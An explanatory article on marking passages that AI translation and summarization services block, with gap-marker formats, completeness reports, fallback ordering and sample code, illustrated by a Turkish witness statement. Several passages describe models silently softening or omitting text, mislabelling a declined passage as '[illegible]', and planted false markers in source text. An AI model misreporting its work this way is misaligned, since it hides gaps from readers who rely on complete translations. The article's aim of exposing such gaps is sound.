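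A reply from Microsoft's speech service can contain both censored and uncensored versions of a transcript. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, the profanity filter applies to the display text, but not to the word-by-word results or two other forms of the transcript. If a recorded witness quotes the insult "whore" and the filter masks it, software could recover the word from the unfiltered forms, unless Microsoft has withheld it from those too.

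### What a gap marker should say

These practices suggest five things that a gap marker should tell the reader.

| Information | Example | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | "Paragraph 7, on page 2 of the original" | To find the passage in the source |
| Extent | "13 words" | To judge how much is missing and what a translator would charge |
| Cause | "Blocked as possibly harmful" | To rule out a bad scan or a gap in the original |
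| Who decided | "The translation company's safety filter" | To know whom to ask, and that the witness and the court did not remove it |
| What to do next | "A Turkish interpreter can translate it" | To get the missing content |

A service's reply often includes the cause of a gap, as Anthropic's refusal category does. If the category is empty, the software should state in the marker that the service gave no reason, rather than guess at one.

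The service's own explanation may also be unsuitable for a document. Anthropic's sample explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm". That makes sense to the developer who sent the request, but a similar sentence in the middle of a witness statement might suggest that the witness had done something wrong. It would be fairer to write that an automatic filter blocked the paragraph and that such filters sometimes block harmless text.

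### One translation in four versions

Suppose the lawyer has a 12-paragraph extract from the Turkish statement, and a filter blocks paragraph 7. The silent version reads:

> I heard the bell and opened the door. It was a man I used to work with.
>
> My neighbour drove me to hospital.

The marked version has a note in the right place:

> I heard the bell and opened the door. It was a man I used to work with.
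>
> [Paragraph 7 of the Turkish original (page 2, 13 words) is missing here. The translation company's safety filter blocked it, possibly by mistake. A Turkish interpreter can translate it.]
>
> My neighbour drove me to hospital.

The lawyer now knows that something is missing between the front door and the drive to hospital, so she can't reasonably write that the witness gives no account of an attack. But she still has to find the missing paragraph in a document she can't read.

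The third version saves her the search by leaving the source text in place:

> I heard the bell and opened the door. It was a man I used to work with.
>
> [The translation company's safety filter blocked paragraph 7 (page 2, 13 words), possibly by mistake. The Turkish text follows. A Turkish interpreter can translate it.]
>
> Kapıyı kapatmaya çalıştım. Bana orospu dedi, beni duvara bastırdı ve iki parmağımı kırdı.
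>
> My neighbour drove me to hospital.

She can send those two sentences to an interpreter or paste them into another translation program. A colleague who reads Turkish would understand them, and a search for "duvar", the Turkish word for "wall", would find them. This version suits most blocked testimony, because the user already has the source and the software reveals nothing new. A page reference is safer for sexual depictions of children, where each new copy does harm, and for documents that will go to people who never had the original.

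The fourth version adds a completeness report at the end of the marked text:

> Completeness report
>
> - Paragraphs in the Turkish original: 12
> - Paragraphs translated: 11, all by the main model
> - Missing: paragraph 7 (page 2, 13 words), blocked by the translation company's safety filter
> - Checks: stop reasons and paragraph count. Nobody has compared the wording with the original.

The report would help someone who manages hundreds of statements list the incomplete ones. It also lets a researcher calculate how far the missing statements could change a result. Neither check can detect softened wording, so without the last line, readers might take "11 paragraphs translated" as a guarantee that all 11 are accurate.

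The report can't replace the marker, because a reader who copies one page into a court filing won't copy the report with it. Readers who don't get to the end would still see a line at the top, such as "11 of 12 paragraphs translated".

Summaries depend more on reporting, because the software rewrites the text and a gap has no obvious place in it. If a filter blocks the ninth of 14 chunks, the software can add a line under the finished summary: "This summary doesn't cover pages 31 to 34, which a safety filter blocked." The software has to store the blocked page numbers outside the text and add the line after the last round of merging, because the merging model may drop a marker left in the text.

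This line covers blocked chunks, but not facts that the model left out of a chunk it did summarize. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes an interface that could help lawyers find those facts. It shows two AI summaries of a deposition side by side and highlights the sentences that cover the same fact. It also lists facts from the deposition that appear in neither summary. The lawyer would see "two broken fingers" as a missing item. This works only if the list of deposition facts includes the assault, so the program that builds the list must report its own blocked requests.

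### Saving a passage only after it passes

Yu's translation system separates showing text from accepting it. Each piece of text can be in one of three states:

- Buffered text has arrived from the model, but the reader can't see it yet.
- Visible text is on the reader's screen, but the software may still replace it.
- Committed text has passed the final checks, and the software has recorded the chunk as complete.

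The system holds back the first 64 characters of each reply and checks them for signs that the model is repeating its instructions or copying the source. If the opening looks normal, the system releases it and shows the rest as it arrives. In one recorded case, a model repeated its instructions on the reader's screen. Holding back the opening would have prevented this but delayed the first text by about 1.5 seconds.

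When the reply ends, the system runs its full set of checks, including the one for large omissions. If the chunk passes, the software commits it. If a filter stopped the reply, the software removes the partial text from the screen and tries other systems in a fixed order:

1. A language model chosen for how it handles filtered material gets up to 35 seconds.
2. A separate machine translation service gets up to 20 seconds, if the operator has set one up.
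3. An emergency machine translation service gets the remaining time, with at least 10 seconds in reserve.

The system rejects output from the two machine translation services unless they translate all the remaining text in the chunk, because a timeout could otherwise produce a partial translation that looks complete. Retries also need a limit. In a replay of one failure, an earlier version of the system sent 104 requests. Yu reduced this to 32 by excluding retired models and those the system had already tried.

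A passage translated by a machine translation service gets a provenance label, so the reader's software can show the source text next to it or offer to try again. Yu argues that a complete machine translation is better than a silent gap, as long as the reader can tell it apart from the requested model's work.

The system treats every chunk as interrupted until it passes. If all the fallbacks fail, the chunk stays on that list for a retry or a human translator, and the finished chunks around it remain in place. A simple program can use the same principle by starting with a gap marker and replacing it only when it has an acceptable translation:

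```
pieces = []
record = []

for number, chunk in enumerate(split(document), start=1):
    text = gap_marker(number, chunk)      # assume the chunk is missing
    source = "missing"

    for model in [main_model, fallback_model]:
        reply = ask(model, chunk)         # returns errors as replies
        if passes_checks(reply, chunk):
            text = reply.text
            source = model                # for the provenance label
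            break

    pieces.append(text)
    record.append((number, source))

save(join(pieces), record)
```

An error, an empty reply or a refusal that the checks detect now leaves a marker in the text. The `record` list supplies the data for the completeness report and the provenance labels. A full version would also save each stop reason so the marker could include the cause.

Yu published a simplified version of the system with 38 tests, all of which it passes. The tests check that the software responds correctly to a given event, for example by sending a blocked chunk to the next system or labelling a machine translation. They use no replies from live services, so they don't show how well the system would detect real omissions. Yu also hasn't tested the design on legal or medical documents.

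### Stopping, asking, switching models or calling a translator

Yu's system switches to another translation system automatically, but software can handle a blocked passage in other ways.

A tool can stop the whole job when a passage is blocked, as the summarizer wdoc does. This avoids delivering an incomplete document and may be the right choice if the output goes straight into a database that nobody reads. For most other jobs, it would cause too many failures. At PaLM-2's block rate, nearly half of all 500-sentence jobs would fail if blocks were independent.

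Asking the user is more flexible, but a question in the middle of the job can leave the job waiting overnight. It's better to ask at the start whether the software may send blocked passages to a second company. The lawyer may have agreed with her client that only one company will receive the statement. Switching automatically without her permission could get the passages translated but break that agreement.

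If the user allows it, the best first step is probably to send blocked passages to a fallback model and label its output, because systems differ so much in what they block. Qwen3, for example, refused none of the severe Swiss passages that GPT-OSS sometimes declined to translate. But a fallback model can decline too, and Anthropic recommends no fallback for some categories. In other categories, the fallback model may be less capable, so readers have reason to check the passages it translated.

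A provenance label has to apply to the right passage. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) includes code that prints a line such as "claude-fable-5 blocked — continued on claude-opus-4-8". Another sample joins all the text in a streamed reply and prints one model's name in front of it, so if the switch happened partway through, both models' work would appear under one name. The software should either label each model's part or discard the first part and have the second model translate the whole paragraph.

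Federal court transcripts offer a model for such labels. Under the Judicial Conference's rules, the title page states how the reporter recorded the proceedings and produced the transcript. If several reporters worked on it, each must sign a certification.

A human translator can complete almost any document, and for the lawyer's 13 missing words this would be quick and cheap. An archive is harder to complete. If a filter blocked 0.55% of a million sentences, translators would have to complete 5,500 sentences. At 20 words each, that is 110,000 words, about the length of a long novel. The archive could start with the documents that people request and leave markers in the others.

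| Option | Works best when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole job | Nobody will read the output before using it | One blocked passage costs the whole document |
| Ask the user first | The text is confidential | The user must decide before seeing the problem |
| Labelled fallback model | Another system accepts the passage | Quality may change within the document |
| Human translator | Accuracy matters and there are few gaps | Slow and expensive for an archive |

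For the Turkish statement, the software could prompt the lawyer about confidentiality at the start and try a fallback model if she agrees. If that fails, it could leave the Turkish text under a marker. She would then need an interpreter only for the passages still in Turkish.

### Objections to marking

Markers could help people probing a filter find out what it blocks. Because of a similar risk under FOIA, an agency may omit the usual marks if they would themselves cause harm, for example by interfering with a criminal investigation. The Department of Justice expects such cases to be rare. Agencies can also treat a few kinds of record as not subject to FOIA, such as those of an investigation whose subject doesn't know about it. The requester then gets no notice of these records, but each agency has to publish how many times a year it denies a request on this ground.

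The argument for secrecy is weaker in translation, because the person probing the filter already has the source. They can read the stop reason, compare the two texts, or resend ever smaller pieces until they find the blocked one, as Potash did. A silent gap mostly hides the block from readers who can't compare the texts, such as the lawyer. If a company still worries about probing, the marker can identify the paragraph without revealing the words or category that triggered the filter.

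Another objection is that markers interrupt reading. In Tekgürler's first test, nearly one in four sentences of the Ottoman memoir was missing, and a five-part note at each gap would have made the text almost unreadable. A short mark such as "[1 sentence missing]" is enough if the details are in a footnote or the completeness report. Software can also combine neighbouring gaps into one note. If almost every paragraph still has a mark, the software should probably have used a different model.

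Programs that process the text later may delete the marker. A marker made of words would survive wdoc's clean-up, which removes "[...]", but a model that merges summaries could still drop it. The safest approach is to put the marker in the text, keep a separate record of gaps, and compare the two before the software delivers the file. If the record lists three gaps and the file has two markers, a marker is missing.

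A marker can also be wrong, especially if a model writes it. The model might write "[illegible]" for a passage it chose not to translate, or copy a bracketed note from the source as if it were the model's own. Someone who wants to mislead readers could also plant a false marker in the source. Software should therefore write the markers, based on stop reasons and paragraph counts, in a format that source text can't imitate. In court transcripts, bracketed notes are likewise always the reporter's own words.

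This doesn't work for softening, because the software has no signal that "hurt my hand" replaced "broke two of my fingers". Careful marking elsewhere in the document might even make the lawyer trust the softened sentence more. This is another reason for the completeness report to state which checks the software ran and what they can't detect.

### What services, developers and models should do

Only the company that runs the service knows when its filter has blocked a passage, so it should return a distinct stop reason for every block, in every format it offers, and count blocked items separately in batch reports. If it switches models, it should name the model behind each part of the text. Companies could also publish how often their filters block translation requests, by language and category, much as US agencies already publish yearly figures on how many FOIA requests they refuse and why.

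The developer is responsible for the document the reader receives. Their software should check each reply before saving it, mark what is missing and label what a fallback model supplied. Anthropic warns that developers often forget to configure fallback in code that handles retries or background jobs, where it is most likely to be needed. They probably forget gap markers there too. Developers can test for this by replacing one reply with a refusal and checking that the marker appears in the exported file, the summary and the search index.

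A model that declines to process a passage should mark the gap where the passage belongs and leave the surrounding text alone. Developers can make this easier by specifying a short notice in the instructions, such as the paragraph number followed by "NOT TRANSLATED". The model can then decline openly without breaking the output format, and the software can turn the notice into a full marker. A model that receives text with gap markers should keep them.

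### What researchers have tested with users

FOIA marks and court notations have been used for decades, but this doesn't show that readers of AI translations would notice similar marks or act on them. Yu's tests involved no readers. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* describes how its interface could help a lawyer choose between two summaries, which is a different task from spotting a blocked passage.

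The closest user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), concerns chat. It compares five kinds of reply: a plain refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a change of subject, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information without any sign of refusal, which creates an "illusion of compliance". The researchers asked people how far each reply complied and how well it matched their expectations.

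In translation, partial compliance takes the form of a softened paragraph. Readers might well prefer it to a blunt refusal because it is smooth and polite and seems complete. But they don't know what it left out, so their satisfaction ratings are a poor way to choose between softening a passage and marking the gap.

A better test would measure what readers conclude. Researchers could give each of the four versions of the Turkish extract to a different group of lawyers and ask whether the witness describes an attack. Readers of the silent version would probably say no. The researchers could then count how many readers of the other three versions say they can't tell yet.
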